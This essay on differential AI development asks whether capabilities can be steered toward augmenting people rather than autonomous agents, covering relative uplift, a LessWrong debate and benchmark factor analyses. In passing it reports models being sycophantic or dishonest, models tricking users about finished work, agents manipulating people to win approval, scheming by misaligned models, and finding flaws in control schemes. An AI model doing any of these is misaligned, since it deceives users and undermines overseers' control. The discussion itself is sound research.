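# Whether AI capabilities can be sorted by whether they serve humans or autonomous agents

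## What would it mean for a capability to serve humans rather than agents?

Differential development is the attempt to change the order or relative speed at which technologies arrive, so that protective or helpful ones come before dangerous ones. Some people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) hope to apply it by speeding up augmentation ahead of autonomous agents. In augmentation, a person still does or directs the work and does it better with AI's help. An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, without a person directing each step. The company Thinking Machines Lab says it aims to speed up AI that helps people think and work.

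Critics reply that there may be no separate set of capabilities for the plan to target. A good assistant asks sensible questions, explains its results and states its confidence, and an agent working alone seems to need the same skills. Whether this objection succeeds depends a good deal on whether "serve humans" is read as a very strong claim or a fairly modest one.

### Where the idea comes from

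The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development" in 2002, in *Existential Risks*. He doubted that bans would work, because somebody will probably build any feasible technology with large commercial potential, and for a few technologies, such as self-replicating nanobots, one breach of a ban could be fatal. But he thought people could influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order, so vaccines, sensors and protective gear should come before biological weapons. Bostrom called developments that advance offence and defence equally "neutral" from a security perspective. He listed intelligence augmentation among the technologies to pursue vigorously, because it could make people smarter individually and collectively.

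Other entries on Bostrom's list look odd now, such as surveillance and even superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), which he recommended partly because it would speed up defences against nanotechnology. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen doubts that many people today would classify work on superintelligence as protective. He has also heard well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces "obviously" defensive, since they might amplify human thought, and others call them "obviously" offensive, since companies or governments could use them to influence people. Nielsen cautiously concludes that independent judges need to re-evaluate any such label regularly.

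Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, citing low-emission technologies as evidence that deliberate timing can reduce harm. But a solar panel and a coal plant are separate objects, with separate factories and subsidies. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* applies the idea to individual AI capabilities, and includes forecasting and policy advice among those to encourage. These capabilities are much less clearly separate, because an assistant and an agent often contain the same model.

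### How one model becomes an assistant or an agent

A language model starts as a network of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pre-training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network and adjust the weights until it predicts that text well. The resulting base model holds a great deal of information but has little fixed character. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by over 100 experts, explains that post-training then shapes the model for use. Some of post-training is further training on chosen examples, and much of the rest is reinforcement learning.

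In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This cycle repeats many times. The scores may come from human preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as a passed test or an accepted proof. Developers call a score from an automatic check a verifiable reward. The setting where the model acts and earns its reward is called a training environment. For coding, it might contain a broken program, a terminal and a set of tests. For conversation, developers can use a user simulator, an AI that plays the human user.

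To make a chat assistant, a developer gives the trained model standing instructions about how to behave and a chat window where people can type. An agent also needs tools and a loop. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The model reads the goal and writes a request for an action, such as searching the web or running a piece of code. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. The loop ends when the task is complete or when it reaches a limit the developer set.

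Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes the code for this as often straightforward. It also describes a common arrangement for larger jobs, in which one model, the orchestrator, splits a task, hands out the parts to AI workers called subagents, and combines the results. The orchestrator and subagents may be copies of the same model with different instructions.

Some of the agency is in the model itself rather than the surrounding software. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), today's agents owe much of their skill to targeted development in the laboratories, including reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which improves how models plan over many steps and use tools. That skill is in the weights, so it is present whether the developer ships the model as an agent or in a chat window.

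### Capabilities, propensities and products

Anyone who wants to sort AI by whom it serves has to decide whether to sort capabilities, propensities or products. A capability is what a system can do, a propensity is what it tends to do, and a product is a model together with the instructions, tools and interface that someone builds around it for a particular use.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference between capability and propensity mathematically. For a capability, the chance of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More ability therefore always raises the chance of success. For a propensity, the paper multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, so success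 is likely only when the propensity is within a certain range. In a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, for example, the middle option has the highest expected value, at $15. A system that is too risk-averse takes the $10 and one that is too reckless takes the 1% chance, though both may be able to do the arithmetic.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed six families of models towards one tendency or its opposite, and found that capabilities and propensities together predicted performance better than either did alone. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) have since written scales for 28 propensities in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, including cooperativeness and the habit of answering like an expert without being one. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the European Union's Code of Practice also has AI providers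 examine propensities as a source of risk beyond capabilities.

This distinction matters for augmentation because some of what people want from an assistant is a propensity rather than an ability. A model may be able to write an excellent clarifying question and still guess instead of asking. Training it to ask people more often changes a propensity and need not add any ability. But propensities are also fairly easy to change. The researchers shifted their models' propensities with prompts alone, so if one developer prompts a model to favor working with people, another developer's prompt may well reverse that.

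Products are easier to sort than capabilities. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) considers a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. It keeps the model, tools, computer and request the same and varies only the user's role. At the lowest level of autonomy, the user is an operator who plans the research, while the system suggests search terms and summarises reports on demand. As autonomy increases, the user becomes a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and finally an observer. On this account, autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. However, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks.

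Feng and colleagues define the "user" as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. A system built to consult its user at every turn may therefore be consulting an AI orchestrator, with no person involved. To say that a design serves people, one has to identify the recipient, meaning whoever receives and uses the output, which could be a person, another AI, or the same AI at a later step.

Aviation products can be sorted by whether they assist the pilot or take over the flying, even when they rely on the same underlying abilities. In *A Better Way to Think About AI*, Autor and Manyika (2025) contrast the autopilot, which flies the aircraft, with the head-up display, a transparent screen that places flight data in the pilot's line of sight. The display is a pure collaboration tool, and the pilot's hands stay on the controls. Airlines have found that planes suffer fewer tail strikes and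 burst tyres when pilots land with the display than when automatic systems land the plane. So an airline can choose the product that keeps the pilot in practice. But a better airspeed sensor would improve both products, and the objection to differential development is about underlying abilities that, like the sensor, serve both kinds of product.

### Three strengths of the claim

In the strongest sense, a capability serves humans if only people can use it. Projecting flight data onto glass comes close, since an autopilot can take the numbers directly. But an autopilot also needs the flight path to be calculated, so that capability doesn't serve only people.

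In a weaker, comparative version, people gain more from the capability than agents do, though agents may use it too. In a third, counterfactual version, people gain more from the capability than from whatever the same effort would otherwise have produced. This third version is close to the spirit of Bostrom's proposal, which concerns the rate and order in which technologies are developed and does not require that a helpful technology be useless to everyone else.

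Relative uplift quantifies the comparison as the gain to a person working with AI divided by the gain to AI working alone. A value above 1 means the pair gained more. A value near 1 corresponds to Bostrom's "neutral" developments, and an exclusive capability would have no finite value because the gain to AI alone would be zero.

Suppose a laboratory can spend one budget either on a new skill, such as giving better explanations, or on ordinary scaling, meaning more computing power and data for the usual training. The success rates below are invented.

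| | Person plus AI | AI alone | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 40% | |
| After the new skill | 65% (+15 points) | 48% (+8 points) | 15 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.9 |
| After ordinary scaling | 62% (+12 points) | 58% (+18 points) | 12 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.67 |

The new skill is dual-use. It improves the lone agent by 8 points, so the exclusive claim is false. The comparative claim is true because the pair gains more, 15 points, and the counterfactual claim is true because scaling would have improved the pair by only 12. A critic who shows that agents benefit from explanations therefore refutes only the exclusive claim. Spending the budget on the skill instead of scaling also leaves the lone agent at 48% rather than 58%. The pair started 10 points ahead of the lone agent. The skill widens that lead to 17 points, while scaling would narrow it to 4.

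Either the comparative or the counterfactual claim can also be true without the other. If the skill had lifted the lone agent by 16 points, the comparative claim would fail, but people would still be better off than with scaling and the agent slightly weaker. A different skill might add 5 points to the pair and 1 to the agent. Its relative uplift would be 5, far higher than in the table, but people would have given up 7 points to get it. Someone very worried about agents might accept that trade, but a hospital probably would not.

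The counterfactual claim holds only if developing the new skill diverts effort from scaling. If the laboratory pays for the skill and still scales, and the gains add, the pair reaches 77% and the lone agent 66%. The agent is then stronger than under either plan alone because the budget is larger, even though the skill is the same.

### What a ratio leaves out

Real measurements would be messier than the table. Autor and Manyika describe an experiment in which MIT researchers gave radiologists predictions from CheXpert, a tool that reads chest X-rays. The tool outperformed two-thirds of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their performance on average. They often overrode it when it was confident and deferred to it when it was uncertain and their own judgement was better. An advance can therefore produce a system that performs well alone but doesn't improve the results of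 people who use it. The numerator of the ratio depends on the people and the interface as well as the model, so a figure for specialists may not hold for beginners.

Relative uplift also depends on the scale used to measure improvement. Measured as a percentage reduction in failures, the invented skill has a relative uplift of 2.25 and scaling has 0.8. The ranking stays the same here, but a change of scale might reverse it if the two values were closer.

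More seriously, a ratio doesn't measure absolute danger. Gains of 15 and 8 points give the same ratio as gains of 30 and 16, but the second pair describes a much stronger agent. The problem is worse if danger has a threshold, for example if an agent can do serious unsupervised damage once it succeeds at 50% of some set of tasks (also an invented figure). The new skill leaves the agent just below that threshold, while scaling takes it above. If the threshold were 45%, both would take the agent above it, and the favourable ratio would add very little safety, however much the skill helped people in the meantime.

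The measurement also doesn't stay valid for long. The 8 points in the table are the agent's gain on the day of the test, before anyone has tried to build on the skill. A laboratory can take a skill it developed for a tutor and use it to train its next agent. Outsiders can do something similar, and Forethought lists third parties fine-tuning permitted models into prohibited ones as a possible risk of its own proposal. Distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another, makes this cheaper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples.

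## Why does every assistance skill seem to double as a part of autonomy?

Critics of differential development often claim that whatever makes a good assistant also makes a good agent. This claim combines four arguments with different premises, and some weaken the idea that a capability can serve humans more than others do.

### Replacing the person with an AI reader

Suppose an assistant traces a fault through a large program and writes a clear summary for the programmer. Another AI could use the same summary. Critics can generalise from cases like this one:

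1. An assistance skill works by producing text or other output that helps its recipient with the rest of a task.
2. An AI can read whatever a person can read.
3. The output helps an AI reader as it would help a person.
4. Autonomous agents contain AI readers.
5. Therefore every assistance skill also improves autonomous agents.

The fourth premise holds. An orchestrator reads reports from its subagents, and even an agent with no subagents reads its own earlier output at each step. On a long job, the software may drop old material from the model's input, and the agent then depends on its earlier notes much as the programmer depends on the summary. In a related point about safety tests, the AI researcher David Krueger argues that a system of language models and tools may be able to do much more than any single model in it. So the ability to write clear notes might look harmless in a chat window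 but still make a team of agents considerably more capable.

The third premise is much weaker, because text only helps a reader who lacks something the text supplies. The orchestrator hasn't seen the files its subagent read, so it lacks the same facts as the programmer and benefits from the same summary. But a good summary for a programmer may also define an unfamiliar term, or put the main finding first because the programmer is short of time. An AI reader that already knows the term and isn't short of time gains little from either.

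How much of a skill carries over therefore depends on how much the two readers' gaps in knowledge overlap. They overlap a lot for facts about the task and very little for background knowledge that models absorbed in pre-training. The overlap also changes over time. As models learn more, defining terms increasingly helps people rather than models. As agents take on longer jobs, they have more to keep track of, so note-taking becomes more of an agent's skill.

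The exclusive claim, that only people can use the capability, is false if even one AI reader shares one gap that the capability fills for people. The argument probably refutes this claim for most skills that produce text. It doesn't refute the comparative claim, that people gain more, because it gives no reason to think that the AI reader gains as much as the person does. To refute that claim too, critics would have to show that the AI lacks roughly everything the person lacks.

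### General ability helps both

A different argument starts from how developers would go about helping people:

1. What mostly limits an AI's usefulness to people is its general ability, meaning its knowledge, reasoning and reliability.
2. So the most effective way to help people more is to raise general ability.
3. General ability also makes AI better at working alone.
4. Therefore developers who set out to help people will mostly strengthen autonomous agents as well.

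In *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, Raymond Douglas (2025) complained that the world seems to be aiming for agents that replace people, and called for more AI that complements them. (Gradual disempowerment is the worry that people will lose their influence over society as AI takes over the work that made them valuable.) Douglas wanted benchmarks that score a person and an AI working together, to give developers a reason to make models good at working with people. Douglas wrote that it is currently harder to train a model to ask questions where appropriate than to trick users into thinking it did what they wanted. Tests with real users are also expensive. Douglas's other suggestions were more tools like Cursor, an AI code editor, for other kinds of work, and more research on how dealing with AI affects people.

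Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that he didn't understand why this would help, since full automation would presumably still arrive quickly. At best it would arrive a little later, or people would get more help from AI in the short period before it did.

Douglas agreed that full automation will probably come eventually, but gave four reasons for doing the work anyway. The main one concerned the period when AI is more capable than a human, but a human with AI is more capable than either alone. Douglas considered this period crucial for getting useful things done, and wanted to lengthen it by improving human-AI teams sooner and delaying the point at which the human becomes redundant.

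The other reasons were more tentative. Developers may be building fully general agents because they are an easy and natural target, so a clear alternative might draw some investment away from such agents. A larger number of healthy interactions between people and AI might help steer later systems towards being friendly. The focus on autonomy may also be leading people to neglect how AI affects its users. Douglas guessed that if someone built good tests of how emotionally healthy a model is to interact with, companies would take easy steps to score well on them.

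Greenblatt was sympathetic to a similar idea in a different setting. To reduce the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, he often thinks about making AI useful earlier, while its general abilities are still too weak to be very dangerous. But he doubted that helping people more would delay autonomous AI. He wrote that the most effective way to provide that help is probably to advance general capabilities, which "will transfer to both". He also thought the effect on investment could go either way, because making AI more useful for some purpose draws people away from work on general capabilities but also attracts more investment in AI as a whole. Any delay would have to be small. And he thought people could be disempowered even while AI was helping them a great deal, if AI companies kept much of the control and the help did not spread widely.

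Some invented dates illustrate the disagreement. Suppose the window opens in month 12 and closes in month 36. A better interface might let teams do more within those two years, or keep the human useful until month 42. If developers instead help people by raising general ability, the window might open in month 6 and close in month 30. People would get help sooner, but the window would still last two years, and they would have six months less to prepare for its end.

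By the end of the exchange, Douglas had agreed with Greenblatt that more uplift makes the problem worse in some ways, but thought it was probably still necessary for a solution. Douglas could also "totally see" Greenblatt being right about whether it would delay autonomy. Another commenter argued that much of the value of AI comes from removing people from a job altogether, and that automating 90% of a job captures almost none of that value. That seems too strong for jobs where a person can easily finish the last tenth, but it suggests why companies might not stop at assistance.

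Neither Douglas nor Greenblatt had measurements, and Greenblatt's central point is about averages. Even if raising general ability is usually the best way to help people, there may be exceptions. An interface is a plausible one because it doesn't change the model's weights. Greenblatt is also open to some targeting. *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (Greenblatt, 2025) proposes that governments require AI developers to let outside firms fine-tune and align their models, so that customers can have models adapted to their own interests.

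The second premise, that raising general ability is the most effective way to help, is the weakest. In Autor and Manyika's example, radiologists did no better on average with a strong tool. Showing them more clearly when to trust it might have helped more than making it more accurate.

The third premise may also have exceptions, though how closely different abilities rise together is a statistical question. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* asks whether the training that makes models better at mathematics and code also makes them worse at philosophy. If it does, a copy saved partway through training might be better at philosophy than the final model. This is only a suggestion so far.

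If the second premise holds, the argument refutes the counterfactual claim that people gain more from the skill than from the best other use of the same effort. The comparative claim could still be true, because a skill may help people more than it helps agents even if ordinary scaling would have helped people more than the skill did.

### People as part of the agent's surroundings

An agent without human direction may still have to deal with people. Someone has to approve the payment or open the locked door, and an agent that needs a roof repaired has to hire a roofer. This gives critics a further argument:

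1. Agents that pursue goals in the world often need permission, information, money or labour from people.
2. An agent that is better at dealing with people gets more of these.
3. Asking, explaining and judging what somebody already knows are ways of dealing with people.
4. Therefore assistance skills help agents to reach their goals.

This could make a skill dangerous without making it part of what the agent can do by itself. An agent that persuades a roofer to repair a roof still can't repair one itself, and its skill at persuading roofers doesn't help with a task that involves no people, such as proving a theorem on an isolated computer.

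On this argument, relative uplift depends heavily on which tasks the testers choose. Suppose, hypothetically, that better explanations raise the success rate of people working with AI by 15 points. If an agent working alone gains 1 point on programming tasks that involve no human contact, the relative uplift is 15. If it gains 15 points on tasks where it must win someone's approval, the relative uplift is only 1. Someone worried about agents that manipulate people would want the second kind of test, but most agent benchmarks are more like the first.

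So the argument refutes the exclusive claim, and it can refute the comparative claim for tasks that involve other people. It is weaker against the counterfactual claim, because ordinary scaling may well make models better at handling people too.

The argument's weak point is its third premise, which treats helping people and influencing them as one skill. The two overlap, because a teacher and a con artist both need to know what the other person believes. But a developer can reward a model either for what people understand afterwards or for what it gets them to do. Rewarding understanding does not specifically train a model to be good at pressure or flattery.

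Two people argued over a version of this question on the forum LessWrong in 2026, during a longer dispute about which abilities to speed up for the sake of AI safety. The critic who started the dispute doubted that better AI would favour campaigners for a pause in AI development, because AI companies would have the most computing power and the best models. The companies could therefore lobby harder for what they wanted, which would probably not be a pause.

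Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, probably wrote the long reply. It mentions "our decision theory dataset", and Oesterheld had announced such a dataset in December 2024. The reply proposes making AI good at assessing whether there should be a pause, an ability that favours whichever side is right. Oesterheld was less sure about a dataset for teaching AI to lobby. Training on pages of substantive argument seemed fine, but training on the psychology of persuasion would be "dicey".

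The distinction between serving humans and serving autonomous agents is useful for assistance skills generally, but a model that can find the best argument for a conclusion has some of what it needs to argue for the opposite.

### Reusing the technique

Even if a skill were useless to agents, the method for teaching it to a model might not be:

1. To improve a narrow assistance skill, researchers have to find a new method, such as a prompt or a training scheme.
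2. A method that works for one skill usually works for others, with some adjustment.
3. Other developers learn of the method.
4. They use it to build better agents.
5. Therefore work on a narrow assistance skill ends up strengthening agents.

In this argument, researchers carry an idea from one model to another, whereas in the argument from general ability the improvement itself transfers within one model. This is therefore the only one of the four arguments that counts against a capability even when the exclusive claim about it is true. It does not affect the comparative claim at the time of the test, but it undermines the counterfactual claim over the longer run, because the full result of the effort includes every later use of the method.

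The LessWrong critic's example was the prompt "let's think step by step", which tends to make a model write out intermediate steps that it can then use in its answer. The prompt worked on a wide range of problems. Although it seemed only to draw out an ability the model already had, it encouraged developers to try new training techniques, which led to reasoning models that developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Somebody who had studied the prompt only as a way to get clearer answers to philosophical questions would have unknowingly helped to build much stronger agents.

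The critic's target was a plan to speed up conceptual reasoning, or reasoning about questions that no experiment or proof can settle. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the work of reducing AI risk requires such reasoning, and that current training neglects it because training methods depend on reliable feedback. A project description on the funding site Manifund likewise calls conceptual research "differentially useful" for AI safety. Greenblatt, the sceptic about human uplift, is also a supporter. He and Julian Stastny suggested speeding up the skills that alignment research needs, because it is safer to hand that research over to AI while models are less capable.

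Many of these researchers therefore want AI to eventually do the work itself, which is automation rather than augmentation. But like people who want better assistants, they face the objection that the skill they want to advance is also part of what they want to hold back.

The critic argued that AI is bad at both safety research and AI development for overlapping reasons, including poor judgement and unreliability on tasks without a clear right answer. Fixing these weaknesses would speed up AI progress in general. Gains from narrower training might also spread to other skills, since training models on logic problems has improved their scores on unrelated mathematics tests.

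Faster progress would in turn leave less time for work that can't be hurried, such as campaigning for a pause or developing technology to verify how others use their computing power. In a hypothetical example on the Effective Altruism Forum, aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces, but the other 100 come in four pieces of 25 years each. An advance that helped safety researchers more than AI developers could still do harm here if it made dangerous systems arrive sooner without shortening the 25-year pieces.

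One commenter objected that better AI researchers would add to the labour available for safety before it was too late. The critic agreed that this would recover some of the lost time, but doubted that having models six months earlier would make it much easier to get bills through Congress.

The critic also doubted that conceptual ability was the main obstacle. People would need to trust the AI before handing over safety research, and current models can still be sycophantic or dishonest. Oesterheld thought models were already aligned enough to be useful, citing Claude Opus 5.5, which helped far more with alignment experiments than Opus 4.1 did. The critic did not claim to be confident that the plan was harmful overall, but thought it was a bad bet when other work looked equally promising and carried less risk.

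Oesterheld agreed that techniques usually generalise, but said that improving philosophy doesn't require a new technique. Researchers could give philosophers microphones, record their discussions and train models on the transcripts. They could build tests for developers to improve their models against. Or they could do the dull work of adapting a known method, such as training on the judgements of an AI grader, by writing suitable questions and instructions for the grader.

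This seems the best answer to the argument from reuse, because it is an objection to the first premise. AI developers already know how to train a model on transcripts. If a set of transcripts makes a model better at philosophy, a company that wants a better coding agent learns very little from that result.

Oesterheld also thought that some methods suit philosophy in particular. In mathematics, a developer can generate an enormous number of attempts and automatically reward the rare one that contains a clever and correct idea. In philosophy, nobody can reliably tell the rare good idea from the many confused ones, so researchers have to use weaker methods such as AI graders. Improving these methods does little for developers who can check answers automatically. But Oesterheld didn't think the methods were very promising to work on, since plenty of people are exploring them anyway.

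The critic offered to reconsider if somebody showed a narrow ability improving without a general mechanism that could work elsewhere. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a 2026 experiment, comes close. Simple fine-tuning made a model better at evaluating arguments about conceptual questions. Most of the improvement was in recognising poor critiques, many of them written by other models. Some of it remained when the researchers rewrote the critiques, so the model had not merely learned to spot a style. Fine-tuning is a general mechanism, so the experiment fails the critic's test as worded. But the test seems too strict, because every developer already uses fine-tuning, and applying it to philosophy as well does not in itself advance autonomous agents.

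### The rare-language analogy

The critic thought supporters of the plan were relying on three claims that don't fit together: that conceptual reasoning is easy to improve, that it overlaps with general capability, and that outsiders can't do much to advance general capability because companies have already found the easy improvements. The critic asked why conceptual reasoning would still be easy to improve if it overlaps with general capability and the easy improvements are gone.

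Oesterheld answered with an analogy in which one of the last speakers of Ainu, an indigenous language of Japan, wants AI models to be able to debate ethics and present mathematical proofs in it. This person could surely make models much better at Ainu, but could probably do nothing to improve their ethical debates in English, even though debating ethics in one language overlaps heavily with debating it in the other. Improving the models' Ainu is easy because nobody else has worked on it and the models already have most of what they need.

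The analogy shows that the three claims can all be true at once. It also describes an unusually good case of augmentation. An agent that already reasons well in English gains almost nothing from learning to reason well in Ainu, but the skill greatly helps someone who wants to learn mathematics in Ainu.

Philosophy may not resemble Ainu. A model that is weak in a rare language mostly lacks vocabulary and grammar, and a modest amount of text can supply some of that. If it is weak in philosophy because it lacks judgement, it may lack the same judgement when it plans a research project. Oesterheld thought this overlap was small for moral philosophy and for other questions that don't involve predictions about the world. He also described a failure that looks more like a local gap. Older Claude models sometimes wrote nonsense such as "because 0>1" when working on decision theory, though he didn't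 recall them getting mathematics wrong elsewhere. A few examples might fix a fault like that.

Scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index partly fit both views. The index combines three tests, the largest of which compares models' ratings of objections to philosophical and strategic positions with experts' ratings. Cooper and colleagues found that the scores of leading models had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, as one would expect if general progress also improved conceptual reasoning. But Claude Opus 5 came first with 73.6 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5, which was Anthropic's strongest model on many other benchmarks.

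### Where companies are not already pushing

Oesterheld worried less about the overlap with general capability than about dangerous abilities that AI companies neglect. Companies already spend so much on general abilities, and on AI research in particular, that a small outside group can hardly make a difference there, but it can make a large difference to a neglected ability. Oesterheld's example of a dangerous one was finding flaws in control schemes, the safeguards that developers design to hold even if a model is working against them.

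The same reasoning applies to assistance. If Douglas is right that companies neglect tests with real users because they are expensive, outsiders who pay for such tests could change a lot, while another outside project on coding agents would change very little. But the neglect alone doesn't show that the change would be for the better.

williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, takes that doubt further. On this view, weakness at conceptual reasoning is a large part of what keeps current models safe. Models are already somewhat misaligned, and the weakness helps to stop them from scheming, which means deceiving people in pursuit of goals of their own. Unlike the first critic, williawa considers the weakness almost independent of a model's overall capability, so developers could in principle cure it or leave it alone without changing much else.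 The supporters of the plan expect better conceptual reasoning to speed up safety work more than it speeds up scheming, and williawa expects the opposite.

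## Do AI abilities rise together, whoever they serve?

If the same general ability makes models both more helpful and more autonomous, models that are good at answering questions should also be good at working alone. Across well over a hundred models, those that do well on one benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, tend to do well on others. But agentic skill varies somewhat separately from other skills, and some behaviour that helps people doesn't consistently improve with ability.

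### Reducing a table of scores to a few factors

Analysts start with a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescale every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't dominate. Then they find the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. This is the first principal component, and a model's total on it can serve as a summary score. The second component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying uncorrelated with the first. Factor analysis, a closely related method, is meant to separate what several benchmarks share from what is peculiar to each.

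The first component captures more of the variance when the benchmarks correlate strongly. If every pair of k benchmarks has correlation r, the share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. For ten uncorrelated benchmarks, that is 10%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. If ten benchmarks all correlated at that level, the first component would capture about 76% of the variance. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

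Published analyses find that a single factor explains much of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores, but their estimates of its share differ. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) attributes 90% of the variance to it, using 19 models and five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and short programs. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% to it, using 156 models and ten benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which includes tests of operating a computer and understanding video, the first component captures only about half. A wider mix of tests probably explains some of the drop, though the models also differ.

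Half is still a large share for so many benchmarks, and all their weights were positive. A test of difficult science questions had a weight of 0.30, and a test of repairing faults in real software, typical work for an agent, had 0.23. So models that answer science questions better also tend to repair software better, as the argument from general ability predicts.

Epoch AI then compared the remaining components with those found in random data of the same shape. Only the second stood out, and its significance was borderline. It gave positive weights to simulated office work, operating a computer and a factory-building game, and negative weights to two visual tests and the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. The analyst thought this pattern suggested a model good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. The five models that scored highest on the component were all from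 Anthropic's Claude family, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Two models with the same general score can therefore differ in agentic strength, apparently because their developers had different priorities. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to limit agentic skill while other abilities improve. But the other end of the "Claudiness" scale is skill at vision and hard mathematics, which isn't the same as skill at helping people. These benchmarks could hardly have revealed a separate factor for helping people, because they score what the model does, not what a person achieves with its help.

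In 2026, Epoch AI added separate indices for fields such as mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. These indices show where a model is unusually strong for its level. They can't show whether models are improving faster at mathematics than at software engineering, because Epoch fits all the indices to the general scale. Someone trying to change the relative speed of two abilities would need that comparison.

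### What a general factor can't settle

Two unrelated AI skills can look like a single skill if developers improved both over the same years. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren of all ages because both increase as children grow. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to correlate more strongly. One of its benchmarks includes models from 2019 to 2025, and the newest would outscore the oldest on almost any test.

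Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers can only improve performance on all of them together. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate and each takes different work to improve, but developers improve them all because customers want models that can do everything.

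The difference matters a great deal for differential development. In the deep world, a developer can't improve a model's help for people without also making it a better agent. In the contingent world, each improvement needs its own funding, so funding different ones would change what models can do. Epoch's analyst considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be better evidence, though training on that data could improve performance on many other tasks.

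The number of factors also depends partly on how researchers choose to analyse the data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recounts an early analysis of 29 models that treated comprehension, language modelling and reasoning as distinct but correlated factors. A later analysis of many more models found a strong general factor plus a mixed factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The general factor explains much of the variance, but not all abilities rise together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between writing short programs and a hard test of general knowledge, though nearly everything else it compared rose together.

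A general score can also understate a specialised model's usefulness. Epoch AI compares its index to an IQ test and says highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own field. A model that was excellent at tutoring and poor at everything else would probably score low. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of each step on such an index comes from modelling assumptions, so a 10-point gain at one level may not equal a 10-point gain at another. The same problem would affect any relative uplift calculated from these scores.

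### Testing whether ordinary progress already delivers a skill

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used a general factor to ask which "safety" benchmarks measured anything beyond ordinary progress. Their method has three steps:

1. Score many models on capability benchmarks and on safety benchmarks.
2. Find the first principal component of the capability benchmarks, and use it to give each model a capability score.
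3. Calculate the rank correlation between the capability scores and each set of safety scores.

A high correlation means that a developer can probably improve the safety score just by building a more capable model. The researchers used the term "safetywashing" for presenting that kind of improvement as progress on safety. They counted correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

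The study tested 26 chat models from the generation of Llama 3 and Mixtral on 12 capability benchmarks, so its figures are now dated. The first principal component of the benchmark scores captured 70.8% of the variance. Capability had a correlation of 82.2% with scores for recognising everyday moral considerations and 81.2% with scores on a well-known test of truthfulness. More capable models were more prone to sycophancy, the habit of repeating a user's preferred answer; capability had a correlation of −66.8% with scores for avoiding it.

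Ren and colleagues also collected plausible verbal arguments about whether each kind of safety work was separate from general capability, and found that the arguments predicted the correlations poorly. That should lower confidence in purely verbal arguments about assistance skills, including the critics'.

The correlation with accuracy also depends on how calibration is measured. It was 95.5% with the Brier score, a common measure, but 20.1% with root mean squared calibration error, another common one. The Brier score adds a calibration error to a term that depends on accuracy. For example, a hypothetical model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. But the accuracy term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second. Lower scores are better, so the first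 model looks better calibrated when it is only more accurate.

Researchers could apply the method to assistance skills such as tutoring by measuring how much students learn from each of 30 models, then correlating the results with the models' general capability. A high correlation would suggest that ordinary progress is already producing better tutors, which would weaken the case for paying to improve tutoring separately. A low correlation would suggest that tutoring won't improve much unless someone works on it specifically.

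Neither result would say whether tutoring skill also helps agents. For that, researchers would need agent scores as well, and would have to remove the part that general capability explains. If x is tutoring, y is agentic skill and z is general capability, the partial correlation does this:

(r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

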